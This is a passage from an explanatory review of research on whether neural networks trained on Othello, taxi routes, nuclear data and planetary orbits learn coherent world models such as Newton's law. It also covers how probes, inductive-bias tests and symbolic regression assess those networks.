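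The discovery also made editing easier. Nanda and colleagues turned an opponent's disc into the current player's by adding the probe's "mine" direction to the representation at each layer. This left 0.10 errors per position, about as few as the earlier method left.

Garg's reanalysis supports the later reading of the network. Someone who knew which player had placed each disc, but ignored every change of colour, could label 80% of squares correctly as black, white or empty. The linear probe for those labels scored 74%, which is −30% of the headroom between that baseline and a perfect score. The probe for "mine" and "theirs" recovered 92% of the headroom, so the network must have kept track of the discs that changed colour.

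### One board, many local rules

Being able to read the board from the network doesn't show how the network computes it. The network seems to have learned many narrow rules, whereas a programmer would write one rule for trapping discs and apply it to every square and direction. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier finding that a single unit roughly follows one of these narrow rules: if somebody has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, mark B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. This rule applies to only one corner of the board, and it can be wrong because an occupied square may hold either player's disc.

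Singh and colleagues searched for such rules automatically. For each unit, they fitted a decision tree with at most four questions about the board and the latest move. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in 913 of 2,048 units. Replacing rule-like units with their trees barely affected accuracy, but removing the units damaged it badly.

They also switched off only the units that seemed to recognise one pattern that makes a particular square legal. Outside the middle of the board, the square's probability fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of cases where that pattern made the square legal, and in 0.76% of cases where a different pattern did. The effect is specific, as the rules predict, but small enough to suggest that the network has other ways of finding the same moves. Nanda and colleagues had already seen signs of this, finding that from about the middle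 of a game, the network often settled on the legal moves before it had finished computing the board.

By Kuhn's standard of simplicity, a large collection of local rules is a poor theory of Othello, even if it is accurate. It may still contain a good account of the board, and what models learn about the board does not seem to depend on one architecture. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and found that they learned very similar features of the board.

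A world model must also represent how the board changes, not just its current state. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) therefore tested whether the network represents the rules. Their linear probes separated legal moves from illegal ones and distinguished three violations: playing on an occupied square, trapping no discs, and playing out of turn. A second method, which needs no labelled examples, uses how far the representation shifts from one move to the next. It ranked an illegal move above a legal one 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They have not yet tested whether changing these parts of the representation would make the network break a particular rule.

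### The taxi network

Some tests can be run without looking inside a network. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents such tests for worlds with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them, such as board games and street maps.

The simplest behavioural test checks whether each predicted step is legal, but a network can pass it without having learned anything about its domain. Vafa and colleagues imagine a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until the whole grid is full. A program that picks columns at random, regardless of what is in the grid, will make a legal move in more than 99% of states. A tester can detect the flaw only by following the game until a column fills up.

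Two proposed tests use longer sequences. A compression test takes two histories that lead to the same state and checks whether the network allows the same continuations after both. A distinction test takes two histories that lead to different states and checks whether the network finds the continuations that are legal in one state but not the other.

To test this, they turned taxi trips in Manhattan into lists of directions and trained networks to predict the next turn. One network learned from the shortest routes between pairs of intersections, another from shortest routes varied somewhat to imitate traffic, and a third from random walks through the streets. The table gives results for the first and third.

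| Test | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on random walks |
|---|---|---|
| Next turn is legal | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
| Linear probe identifies the current intersection | 91% | 99% |
| Compression (1 is perfect) | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Distinguishing continuations found (1 is perfect) | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Valid trips without detours | 99% | 99% |
| Valid trips, detour at 1% of steps | 69% | 99% |
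| Valid trips, detour at 10% of steps | 8% | 100% |
| Valid trips, detour at 75% of steps | 0% | 74% |

To create a detour, the researchers replaced the network's chosen turn with a random legal one that still left a way to reach the destination. The shortest routes in training averaged about 40 directions, so a 1% chance of a detour at each step would put at least one in about a third of trips. About a third of trips failed, which suggests that a single forced turn was usually enough to make the network fail, whereas a driver with a map would find another way.

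Vafa and colleagues also drew the street map that each network's directions implied. Even for the network trained on random walks, the map included streets that ran in impossible directions or had to pass over other streets. Occasional slips couldn't account for this, because when the researchers added errors at the same rate to directions from the true map, the resulting map looked much more like Manhattan.

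That network still handled detours well, so a strange implied map doesn't always mean failure on a practical task. Its training probably helped, since random walks include many turns that sensible drivers avoid. Similarly, an Othello network trained on random games passed the compression and distinction tests, while one trained on championship games failed them, although both had done well on the older tests. In MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding*, Vafa suggests that random players reveal the full range of possible moves, including bad ones that champions avoid.

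### Nuclear physics inside a network

Streets and board games have rules that people wrote or built. Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *From Neurons to Neutrons*, tried to read a network as a source of natural science. They trained networks to predict properties of 3,363 atomic nuclei from the number of protons, Z, and neutrons, N. The main property was binding energy, the energy needed to pull a nucleus apart. Physicists have a standard approximation for it, which comes from treating the nucleus as a drop of liquid. With A = N + Z, it is

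E = a₁A − a₂A^(2/3) − a₃(Z² − Z)/A^(1/3) − a₄(N − Z)²/A + δ(N, Z)

The first term grows with the volume of the nucleus. The next three subtract energy for particles at the surface, for repulsion between protons, and for unequal numbers of protons and neutrons. The last depends on whether N and Z are even or odd, because protons and neutrons tend to form pairs.

The networks received N and Z as arbitrary labels, so nothing in the input indicated that 51 follows 50. Kitouni and colleagues used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which representations vary most. In networks that learned to predict binding energy, the numbers lay in order along a helix. Even and odd numbers also separated, more clearly in networks that predicted new nuclei more accurately. Lengthening the helix raised the predicted energies, much as a larger volume term would.

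They then compared components of the last layer before the output with terms from nuclear theory. The largest component resembled the volume term and another resembled the pairing term. A third had a staircase pattern that the liquid-drop formula lacks. It matched a correction from the shell model, which explains why nuclei with certain "magic" numbers of protons or neutrons are especially stable.

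Some matches are more convincing than others. Almost any quantity that increases with the size of a nucleus will look like the volume term, whereas few would produce the staircase. The network also kept most of its accuracy when the researchers retained only a few of these components, which is some evidence that it relied on them. But the researchers mostly recovered physics they already knew. A computer search for a formula based on the network's last layer found one that predicted binding energy better than the standard formula but was harder to interpret. The researchers were still trying to decode the remaining differences, which they hoped to turn into corrections to the shell model.

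### Decoding, use and transfer

People who claim that a network "has a world model" often conflate three findings: that a quantity can be decoded from the network, that the network uses it, and that the network carries it over to new tasks.

Probes establish only that people can decode the quantity from the network. For example, a probe of the taxi network trained on shortest routes could usually identify which intersection the trip had reached, yet the network often allowed different continuations after two routes to the same intersection.

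Researchers can show that a network uses a representation by editing it and checking whether the output changes as expected. When they edit the Othello network's internal representation of the board, its predicted moves change in the right way, so it does use that representation. This evidence covers only the task the network was trained on, predicting legal moves.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether Othello networks would use the board for other tasks. They fine-tuned the networks on small new tasks that depended on the board, a method they call an inductive bias probe, and found that the networks tended to group together boards with the same legal moves. A network can do this without distinguishing every board, since many different boards allow the same moves.

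Transfer matters most for a theory because it bears on Kuhn's criterion of scope, but it is hard to test cleanly because fine-tuning changes the network under study. Internò and colleagues tested networks on a simulated supernova that the networks predicted badly. Linear probes recovered little about internal energy, but fully fine-tuned networks estimated it much more accurately, apparently because they had learned the quantity during fine-tuning. The researchers argue that fine-tuning can also destroy earlier knowledge, so neither success nor failure after fine-tuning clearly shows what a network had already learned.

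### Finding what nobody has named

A probe's main limit is that it finds only what the tester already knows to look for. Li and colleagues looked for black and white, and concluded that the network's code for the board appeared to be nonlinear. A simpler, linear code already existed in the network, but nobody had tried the labels that would reveal it. In a science whose basic quantities are still unknown, testers may have no labels to try.

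Behavioural tests have a related limit, since they depend on existing knowledge of the domain. Vafa and colleagues could score the taxi networks because they had a map of Manhattan. An equivalent test for a living cell would need an equally reliable account of the cell's states.

Methods that search without labels avoid part of the problem. Principal component analysis would have revealed the staircase in the nuclear network even if nobody had proposed the shell model. Physicists would then have needed measurements on other nuclei to find out whether the unexplained pattern existed in nature or only in the network.

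## Did networks trained on planetary orbits learn Newton's law?

Physicists know the right theory of planetary motion, so researchers can check a network against it. Vafa and colleagues concluded in 2025 that a network that predicted orbits almost perfectly had not learned Newton's law of gravitation. Two groups replied in February 2026. One attributed the failure to the way the network received positions and to how far back its input went. The other argued that the test had damaged what the network had learned.

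### Ten million simulated solar systems

Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. Each system had one star and up to ten planets, and the researchers wrote it out as a list of positions a week or six months apart. The network had to predict the next positions. The researchers divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins covering −50 to 50 astronomical units (AU), where 1 AU is the Earth's distance from the Sun, so each bin was about 0.014 AU wide, or roughly two million kilometres. The network predicted a position by choosing one bin for x and one for y.

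On new solar systems, the predictions had an R² above 0.9999, meaning they accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the true values. Even 100 steps ahead, their squared error was about a thousandth of the squared error from assuming the planet hadn't moved.

Kepler's laws would have been enough to predict these orbits. The simulated planets did not pull on one another, and the researchers computed each path from Kepler's equation, which gives a planet's place on its ellipse at any time. In a thread about the study, Vafa (2025) acknowledges that Newton added little if orbits are all that matters. But Newton's laws also explain pendulums, cannonballs and rockets. "Predictions apply to one task," he writes. "World models generalize to many." On this view, testing whether a network learned Newton's law requires giving it a new task.

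### The inductive bias probe

A few examples of a new task never settle how a learner should treat the remaining cases. What it does with them depends on its inductive bias, the kind of pattern it tends to adopt when the data allow several. Vafa and colleagues measure this bias in four steps:

1. Choose a candidate world model, which assigns a state to every input. In Othello, the input is a list of moves and the state is the board.
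2. Make up many small tasks whose answers depend only on the state. For games, a coin toss gives each state the label 0 or 1. The researchers made 100 of these tasks, with 100 examples each.
3. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the network on each task.
4. Give every copy the same new inputs and compare the answers.

Two scores summarise the comparison. Before rescaling, they are

respecting states = P(same answer | same state)

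distinguishing states = 1 − P(same answer | different states)

After rescaling, 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than an uninformative network.

Suppose a walker starts at position 1 on a line and can step right (R) or left (L). The histories R and RRL both end at position 2, while RR ends at position 3. The table shows what three imaginary networks would do if the researchers fine-tuned ten copies of each, with new coin tosses for each copy.

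| How the network extrapolates | Copies that treat R and RRL alike | Copies that treat R and RR alike | Respecting | Distinguishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By position | 10 | About 5 | 1 | 1 |
| By the last step only | About 5 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| One answer for everything | 10 | 10 | 1 | 0 |

Even a network that tracks position perfectly will treat R and RR alike about half the time, because two coin tosses match that often. The last row shows why one score isn't enough.

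Vafa and colleagues ran the probe on walks of this kind, which they call a lattice, and on Othello. All the networks had learned their original task well. Their top prediction was always a legal step on the lattice, and it was a legal move in Othello at least 99% of the time. Some of the scores are below. LSTM and Mamba, two alternatives to the transformer, read a sequence one item at a time and keep a running summary of it.

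| Network | Lattice: respecting | Lattice: distinguishing | Othello: respecting | Othello: distinguishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, random starting parameters | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Transformer, trained to predict moves | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| LSTM, trained to predict moves | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Mamba, trained to predict moves | 0.57 | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.73 |

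The lattice here had five positions, and the networks did better on shorter lattices. After learning to predict Othello moves, the transformer had no stronger bias toward the board than it had with random parameters. Its distinguishing score was only 0.46 for pairs of boards that allow the same moves, compared with 0.63 for other pairs.

These scores miss some of what carries over to new tasks, though. When the researchers fine-tuned transformers to tell which colour had more discs, the one trained on Othello moves was right 96% of the time, against 75% for one that started from random parameters. Training on moves had clearly helped, although neither of the transformer's probe scores had improved.

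### Five formulas for gravity

An orbit's state consists of the two masses and the planet's position and velocity relative to the star. Vafa and colleagues made 100 tasks whose answers were weighted sums of these numbers, so orbits in nearly the same state should have received nearly the same answer. The fine-tuned networks often gave such orbits different answers, and gave similar answers to orbits in very different states.

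Next, the researchers fine-tuned the network to predict the gravitational force on a planet, F = Gm₁m₂/r², where m₁ is the planet's mass and m₂ the star's. Given 1% of the true forces in the real solar system, the network predicted the rest poorly. The researchers then fine-tuned it on about 9,000 simulated systems and collected its predictions for other systems. To these they applied symbolic regression, a computer search for a short formula that fits data. They ran the search on five samples and got five formulas, none of them Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not depend on distance.

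Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. But every sample was drawn at random from the same test set, and the same fine-tuned network made all the predictions. It seems more likely that the predictions followed no short formula, and that the search fitted chance features of each sample. The search could use only addition, multiplication, sines, cosines, exponentials and reciprocals, which may explain the nested cosines.

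As a check, the researchers applied the same search to a method that had access to the true state, and the search found Newton's law all five times. This method estimated each force from the two most similar examples in its training data. It contained no law of gravitation either, so finding the right formula shows that the force predictions are accurate, whatever method produced them.

The network also had a harder task than that method. A planet's own mass cancels out of its motion, because m₁a = Gm₁m₂/r² reduces to a = Gm₂/r², so its path alone doesn't determine the force on it. To compensate, the researchers added two true forces from each test system to the fine-tuning data. They also repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of comparable mass, whose paths depend on both masses. The search still returned an incorrect law, F ∝ m₁/eʳ.

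Three language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) did poorly on a smaller version of the task. They received a planet's positions and ten force values, with no hint that the values were forces, and had to fill in the other 440. Their training had included Newton's law in words, but most of their answers did not follow it.

### What the bins did to space

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, attribute part of the failure to the bins. The network starts with a random list of 768 numbers for each bin, so it has to learn from the data which bins are close together. The researchers fitted a linear probe to the lists in the network that Vafa and colleagues had released, to test whether a weighted sum of the numbers could recover each bin's coordinate. The R² was only about 0.86. When they plotted a circular orbit from the recovered coordinates,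 the points fell into four fuzzy clumps.

They call this a "deal breaker", because the force depends on distance and a network can't compute distances without a good map. That seems too strong, because they probed only the network's first stage and acknowledge that the network might store a better map in a form that a linear probe can't detect. The network also predicted positions with an R² above 0.9999, so its later layers must have distinguished nearby bins somehow.

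Their experiments do show that using so many bins makes a map harder to learn. With points on simple sine waves, the share of variation that the probe missed followed

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 V^1.33 / D^1.15

where V is the number of bins and D the amount of training data. Doubling the bins therefore multiplied the missing share by about 2.5, and doubling the data cut it by slightly more than half. At larger scales, extra data helped less and less, while going from 7,000 bins to 128 helped a great deal.

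The alternative is to give the network the coordinates themselves. Vafa and colleagues tried this and found that bins worked better. Liu and colleagues found that this was likely because small errors build up when a network forecasts many steps by feeding its predictions back in. Their simulated planets fell into the sun or flew off to infinity. They fixed this by adding random noise to the past positions during training, so that the network learned to correct for errors. With the right amount of noise, continuous coordinates worked better than bins at every amount of training data they tried.

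### Ellipses from 100 positions, forces from two

Even with these changes, the network did not represent forces precisely. Liu and colleagues then varied the context length, the number of past positions the network can use. They probed its layers for the components and size of the force, and for quantities that describe the whole ellipse, such as the lengths of its axes. The table gives approximate R² values.

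| Past positions available | Ellipse | Force | Forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.998 | 0.9 | More accurate |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.999 | Less accurate |

The researchers call the network given 100 past positions Keplerian, because it seems to fit an ellipse to those positions and continue the curve. They call the network given two positions Newtonian, because it seems to compute the force and use it to work out the next step. The Keplerian network forecasts better over long stretches, which they attribute to its lower sensitivity to noise. Each network also represents the other's quantities, but less accurately.

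Liu and colleagues chose two positions because Newton's laws are second-order. The force determines the acceleration, so a planet's position and velocity are enough to work out what happens next, and two recent positions supply both. For a short time step Δt,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + aΔt²

where a is the acceleration. For example, take a circular orbit of radius 1 with GM = 1 and Δt = 0.2, the values of GM and Δt in their simulations. The planet is now at (1, 0), and one step ago it was at (0.9801, −0.1987). Without gravity, it would continue in a straight line to (1.0199, 0.1987). The acceleration has size 1 and points toward the star, so it shifts the planet by 0.04, to (0.9799, 0.1987). The true position is (0.9801, 0.1987).

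Everything in this rule except the acceleration is simple arithmetic on the two positions, so a network limited to two positions has little to learn besides the acceleration. The limit builds in something close to Newton's second law, which relates force to acceleration. It does not build in the law of gravitation, so the network still had to learn from the data that the pull points toward the star and weakens with the square of the distance.

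But that is only part of Newton's law. GM (the gravitational constant times the star's mass) was 1 in every simulated system, so the force per unit of the planet's mass depended only on the planet's position. A network trained on these data could not learn how gravity depends on the star's mass.

The conference version of *From Kepler to Newton* argues that assumptions such as locality in time need not contain much knowledge of the law itself. This has some merit, since many physical laws are local in time and a scientist in an unfamiliar field could reasonably try short contexts. But she would need a reason to prefer them, because the 100-position network made better forecasts. Somebody who did not know Newton's laws and picked the most accurate network would have ended up with ellipses.

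In *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, a blog post about the work, Liu doesn't recommend strictly limiting context in general, because tasks such as generating video need a long memory. He suggests restricting only some parts of a network to local context, or training on more varied motion, because fitting ellipses fails for chaotic systems while Newton's laws cover both those systems and elliptical orbits. He also thinks more than one world model can fit the same domain, since people can predict the flight of a ball without solving Newton's equations.

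### Did fine-tuning damage the network?

Internò and colleagues trained a replica of the original transformer, including its bins, and compared methods for extracting the force from it. Their preferred method keeps the network frozen and fits a linear probe to one of its later layers. They tested each method on 50 sets of orbits unlike those in training.

| Method | Average error | Correlation with true force |
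|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the raw positions | 65% | 0.45 |
| Linear probe on the frozen network | 25% | 0.91 |
| Fine-tuning the last layer only | 45% | 0.65 |
| Fine-tuning the whole network | 82% | 0.05 |

Full fine-tuning changed the early layers very little and the later ones a lot. The units that changed most tracked the planet's speed and its distance from the star less closely than before, but tracked mass just as well. On the real solar system, the fine-tuned network's forces for Jupiter had a correlation of about −0.9 with the true ones, as though the Sun were pushing the planet away. The frozen network did better on most planets, but its forces for Venus had a correlation of only about 0.4, and the size of its force for Uranus was off by about 70%.

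Their explanation is that the fine-tuning data were too narrow, with every star having the same mass, so the network could reduce its error by discarding general information about motion. This fits the experiment on the real solar system, where every planet orbits the same Sun. It is less convincing for the five formulas, because Vafa and colleagues varied the star masses in that experiment from 0.5 to 5 times the Sun's. The comparison in the table may also be uneven. The linear probe apparently learned from 10,000 trajectories as varied as the original training data, so part of its advantage may come from better examples.

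Internò and colleagues also report that symbolic regression on the frozen probe's output recovered the inverse-square law. Their best formula was 0.1/r² plus a sine term that they treat as noise. It lacks the product of the two masses, and two other candidates from the search have no 1/r² term. In one of those, F ≈ 1/(1/r + 1.16), gravity gets stronger as the planet moves away. The correlation of 0.91 supports the claim that the frozen network contained information about the force better than these formulas support the claim that it contained Newton's law.

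### Stars and a supernova

The case against fine-tuning is stronger in the fluid simulations that Internò and colleagues used. For the supernova, which the networks predicted badly, the best linear probe's estimates of internal energy were off by 140% on average, with a correlation of about 0.2. Full fine-tuning reduced the error to 18% and raised the correlation to 0.71. Someone who saw only the fine-tuned result might conclude that the original network represented the star's energy well.

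In a simulated red supergiant, a very large and turbulent star, the best network predicted the gas's behaviour well. A linear probe on the network had a correlation of 0.91 with the true energy, compared with 0.25 for a probe on the raw inputs. Symbolic regression turned the probe's output into E ≈ 1.45P + 0.42ρv², where P is pressure, ρ is density and v is the speed of the gas toward or away from the star's centre. The researchers interpret the second term as a correction for the energy of the moving gas, and cite its correct units as support. But they had set the search to penalise formulas with the wrong units very heavily, so almost any term it returned would have had the right ones. In the simpler turbulent gas, the search gave E ≈ 1.48P, close to the correct 1.5P, though pressure was one of the network's inputs.

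### How far the two replies agree

The replies describe the original network differently. Liu and colleagues argue that it lacked the map it would need to compute a force. Internò and colleagues argue that a network of the same design encoded the force approximately, without any of the extra assumptions. They present Liu and colleagues' work as a way to make that encoding exact.

Some of the disagreement comes from where the two groups looked. The poor map was in the network's first stage and the force was in its tenth layer, and the layers in between can combine and reshape the first stage's output. The groups also describe similar numbers differently. A correlation of 0.91 corresponds to an R² of at most 0.83. Liu and colleagues got about 0.9 for forces in their 100-position network, but count this as only partial success because the two-position network reached 0.999. The tests differed,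 since Internò and colleagues used unfamiliar orbits, but neither group has shown that a network with a long context represents the force exactly.

A linear probe may also find the force in a network that never computes it. Rearranging the rule for the next position gives

a ≈ (next position − 2 × current position + previous position) / Δt²

which is a weighted sum of three positions. If a network represents its past positions and its next prediction, a linear probe can add them up in this way, even if the network made the prediction by continuing an ellipse. Small errors in the positions grow when divided by Δt², so the result would be imperfect, as it was for the 100-position network. The probe on raw positions that Internò and colleagues used as a control had no access to the next prediction, so it doesn't rule this out.

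Vafa and colleagues appear not to have published an answer to either reply as of early December 2026, but they anticipated parts of the dispute in their original paper. They designed their probe to measure how a network learns new tasks, partly because of doubts about what probes on fixed representations show. They also expected built-in physics to help, and cited earlier work that recovered the law of gravitation from a network with Newton's laws of motion built in. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, Vafa limits the claim to what such models have done so far, not what they are capable of.

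### Does the network use the force?

None of the three groups tested whether changing an orbit network's internal representation of the force changes its predictions to match. Liao and Cao (2026) ran a similar test for energy in *The Objective Decides*. They trained networks to predict the next state of a pendulum, a planet and several other systems, and found the direction in each network's representation from which a probe could read the energy. They then replaced the value along that direction with the value from another state and checked whether the prediction shifted to match.

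For the pendulum, the probe recovered the energy with an R² of 1.00, but the correlation between the swapped energy and the change in the prediction was −0.01. For the planet, the R² was 0.80 and the correlation was −0.02. These networks seem to encode the energy without using it to predict the next step. However, the method can miss cases where a network does use a quantity, because the network may hold other copies of it that the swap doesn't change.

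A network can predict the next state without using energy, because the current position and velocity already determine that state. But a network given only two positions can hardly predict the next one without computing something equivalent to acceleration, so the two-position network probably does use the force. It is less clear that the frozen network uses the force or that the 100-position network uses the ellipse. Both might be by-products, like the energy.

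A law should also hold beyond the training cases. Chen, Parker and Arora (2026), in *LAWFUL*, note that neither the original study nor the work on context length checked whether the parts of a network that seem to implement a law do so over the law's whole range. They propose changing a physical quantity by a known factor and comparing the network's response with the one the law requires. They tested this on a network that predicts radar signals from a walking person's movements. Under the Doppler law, f = 2v/λ, the frequency shift f is proportional to the speed v toward the radar, where λ is the wavelength. They scaled the speed up and down and found that half of the network's 18 components could account for 91% of its agreement with the law. An equivalent test for orbits would double the star's mass and check whether the predicted accelerations double.

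Liu and colleagues speculate that a Newtonian network would work in situations far outside its training, while a Keplerian one would fail. Their orbit experiments used only ellipses, so did not test this. A comet that passes the Sun once and never returns would be a suitable test. Its path is a hyperbola, which no ellipse fits, but the force on it follows the same law as the force on a planet.

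## Can what a network has learned be written as an equation?

Both sides of the dispute over fine-tuning used symbolic regression to turn a network's force predictions into a formula they could compare with Newton's law. On the syntactic view, a formula is closer to a theory than a list of parameters is. But the search for a formula can go wrong, and people still have to work out what its symbols refer to.

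### Formulas as trees

Ordinary regression starts from a form that somebody has chosen, such as a straight line, and adjusts the numbers in it. Symbolic regression searches for the form as well. Many programs store each candidate formula as a tree. For a × √a, the top node is ×, one branch is a, and the other is √ with a second a below it, so the tree has four nodes. A search by genetic programming, which borrows its method from evolution, goes roughly as follows:

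1. Generate many small random trees.
2. Tune the constants in each tree and measure its error on the data.
3. Keep the better trees and discard most of the others.
4. Make new trees by mutation, which changes part of a tree, and by recombination, which moves a branch from one tree to another.
5. Return to step 2, and stop when the formulas no longer improve.

For example, a mutation that turns √ into "square" changes a × √a into a × a², which equals a³. Recombination could produce a × √a from two poor formulas, a × (a + 2) and √a − 1, by replacing (a + 2) in the first with the branch √a from the second.

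Longer formulas can nearly always fit the data more closely, so the search also has to penalise length. One way is to minimise

score = error + λ × number of nodes

where λ sets how much accuracy an extra node must buy. PySR, a widely used program, also reports the most accurate formula it found at each length and lets the user compare them.

### Predicting Neptune from five planets

Suppose an astronomer knows the average distance from the Sun, a, and the period, T, of five planets.

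| Planet | a (AU) | T (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.387 | 0.241 |
| Earth | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Mars | 1.524 | 1.881 |
| Jupiter | 5.203 | 11.862 |
| Saturn | 9.537 | 29.447 |

She fits a straight line, a power law in a, and a quartic polynomial, c₀ + c₁a + c₂a² + c₃a³ + c₄a⁴. The best-fitting exponent for the power law is 1.50, as in Kepler's third law, and a^1.5 equals a × √a. She then uses each formula to predict the periods of Neptune, at 30.07 AU, and the dwarf planet Ceres, at 2.77 AU.

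| Formula | Nodes | Mean squared error on the five planets | Ceres (true value 4.60) | Neptune (true value 164.8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line, 3.20a − 2.43 | 5 | 1.97 | 6.45 | 94 |
| Power, a × √a | 4 | 0.00001 | 4.61 | 164.9 |
| Quartic | 17 | 0 | 4.65 | About 1,030 |

The quartic has five adjustable numbers, so it can pass through all five points exactly. It also predicts the period of Ceres, which lies between Mars and Jupiter, well, but it makes Neptune's year six times too long. The quartic would win on error alone, because a × √a misses Jupiter's period by about two days. With λ = 0.01, the scores are 2.02 for the line, 0.04 for the power and 0.17 for the quartic, so the search picks the power, which is Kepler's law.

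Penalising longer equations doesn't always favour the true one. The textbook formula for a pendulum's period is shorter than the full law, and it fits stopwatch measurements of small swings just as well.

### From BACON to PySR

Pat Langley's program BACON, from the late 1970s, found Kepler's third law with a few rules of thumb. If two quantities rise together, it computes their ratio; if one rises as the other falls, it computes their product. On the planets above, a and T rise together, so BACON computes a/T. That ratio falls as a rises, so it multiplies the two to get a²/T. This new quantity rises as a/T falls, so it multiplies those two to get a³/T², which is within 0.3% of 1 for all five planets.

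In 2009 Michael Schmidt and Hod Lipson applied genetic programming to motion-tracking data from laboratory devices, including a double pendulum, and recovered laws such as the conservation of energy. To exclude trivial constants such as sin²θ + cos²θ, which equals 1 however a pendulum moves, they required each candidate expression to predict how the measured quantities change relative to one another.

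AI Feynman, which Silviu-Marian Udrescu and Max Tegmark published in 2020, breaks the search for an equation into smaller searches. *Celestial Machine Learning* (2023) explains that the program trains a neural network on the data, then uses the network to test for properties such as symmetry and separability. If the unknown function is g(x) × h(y), the program can look for g and h separately. Miles Cranmer's PySR uses genetic programming, an earlier approach.

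Sparse regression suits systems that change over time. The best-known version, SINDy (2016), assumes that the rate of change of a quantity u is a weighted sum of a few terms from a list that the user supplies:

du/dt = θ₁Φ₁ + θ₂Φ₂ + θ₃Φ₃ + …

The fit sets most of the weights θ to zero. For the epidemic model described earlier, the list for dI/dt might contain S, I, S², SI and I². On clean data the fit should keep only SI, with weight β, and I, with weight −γ. *Data-driven discovery of governing differential equations across physical systems* (Lou, Xu and colleagues, 2026) points out that such methods fail if the list is missing a term from the true equation. For instance, if infections levelled off as SI/(1 + I), no weighted sum of those five terms would match exactly.

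### Fitting a network first

Each body in the solar system moves under the combined pull of all the others, so the formula for a single pull is only one part of a larger calculation. In 2020, Cranmer and colleagues proposed fitting a network first and then fitting formulas to its parts, a method often called distillation.

The researchers used graph networks, which treat bodies as nodes and pairs of bodies as edges. One small network computes a "message" for each pair. A second takes the sum of the messages that reach a body and predicts the body's acceleration. If the message behaves like a force, researchers can record the first network's inputs and outputs and search for a formula for that part alone. Searching for each part separately greatly reduces the number of formulas to try. If each part takes a million candidates to get right, searching for both at once could take a trillion.

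A message could be any list of numbers, so Cranmer and colleagues penalised the network for using more numbers than it needed. In simulations with known forces, the messages then corresponded to those forces. The researchers also extracted a new formula for the concentration of dark matter in a simulated universe, and found that formulas extracted this way could predict unfamiliar cases better than the network they came from.

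Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022), in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, applied distillation to real observations. They trained a graph network on 30 years of positions for the Sun, the planets and the large moons, then ran symbolic regression on the part of the network that handled pairs of bodies. The resulting formula was equivalent to Newton's law of gravitation. They explain that searching for it directly in the trajectories would not have been practical.

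They had built in two of Newton's laws of motion: the second, that force equals mass times acceleration, and the third, that two bodies exert equal and opposite forces on each other. They also assumed that the laws are the same in every place and direction. They did not supply the masses, so the network had to infer them along with the force. The third law helps with this because, if m₁a₁ = −m₂a₂, the ratio of two bodies' accelerations gives the ratio of their masses.

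Vafa and colleagues' transformer had none of these assumptions, and nobody has obtained the full law of gravitation from it. The graph network had a part with the right inputs for a force law because its designers knew that pairs of bodies attract each other, but they used the data to determine how the force depends on mass and distance.

The assumptions can even contain part of the answer. Xia and Zhang (2026), in *Data-driven Progressive Discovery of Physical Laws*, describe a method that goes from Kepler's third law to Newton's law of gravitation in stages. They had no measurements of force, so they calculated it from each planet's motion with Newton's second law. For a planet of mass m in a circular orbit of radius R and period T, that gives F = 4π²mR/T². Their search then returned this same equation. The search did find something new in the data, that T²/R³ is the same for every planet.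 Combining the two results gives F = GMm/R².

For binary stars, whose masses are comparable, the method found a more general version of Kepler's law, in which (M + m)T²/R³ is constant. This is a better result because the method was not given the sum of the masses. However, astronomers usually calculate these masses from the stars' orbits using Newton's law, so the catalogue may already have contained the relation.

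### A force that is not equal and opposite

Rediscovering a known law tests a method but adds nothing to physics. In *Physics-tailored machine learning reveals unexpected physics in dusty plasmas*, Yu, Abdelaleem and colleagues (2025) studied a system whose forces physicists didn't fully know. A dusty plasma is an ionised gas with small charged particles floating in it. The researchers tracked individual particles in three dimensions in the laboratory and trained a model on their paths.

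They gave the model separate networks for the force between two particles, the force from the surroundings, and the drag of the gas. They allowed the particles to differ from one another and did not require the force of A on B to be equal and opposite to the force of B on A. The model's forces had an R² above 0.99. As a check, they inferred the particles' masses in two independent ways, and the results agreed.

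The forces were strongly unequal. Ions flow down past each particle and gather below it. This region of positive charge can attract a lower particle, while the lower particle repels the upper one. Momentum is still conserved overall, because the flowing ions carry some of it away. Physicists already knew of this effect, but the model measured it precisely. A network with Newton's third law built in, like the one Lemos and colleagues used, could not have represented it.

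The study also corrected two common assumptions. In the standard description, two particles with charges q₁ and q₂ have the potential energy

V(r) = q₁q₂e^(−r/λ) / 4πε₀r

where r is the distance between them, ε₀ is a constant and λ is the screening length, which sets how quickly the plasma hides one charge from another. Theorists often assume that a particle's charge is proportional to its radius and that λ depends only on the plasma. Yu and colleagues found that the charge does not always grow in proportion to the radius, and that λ depends on the size of the particles.

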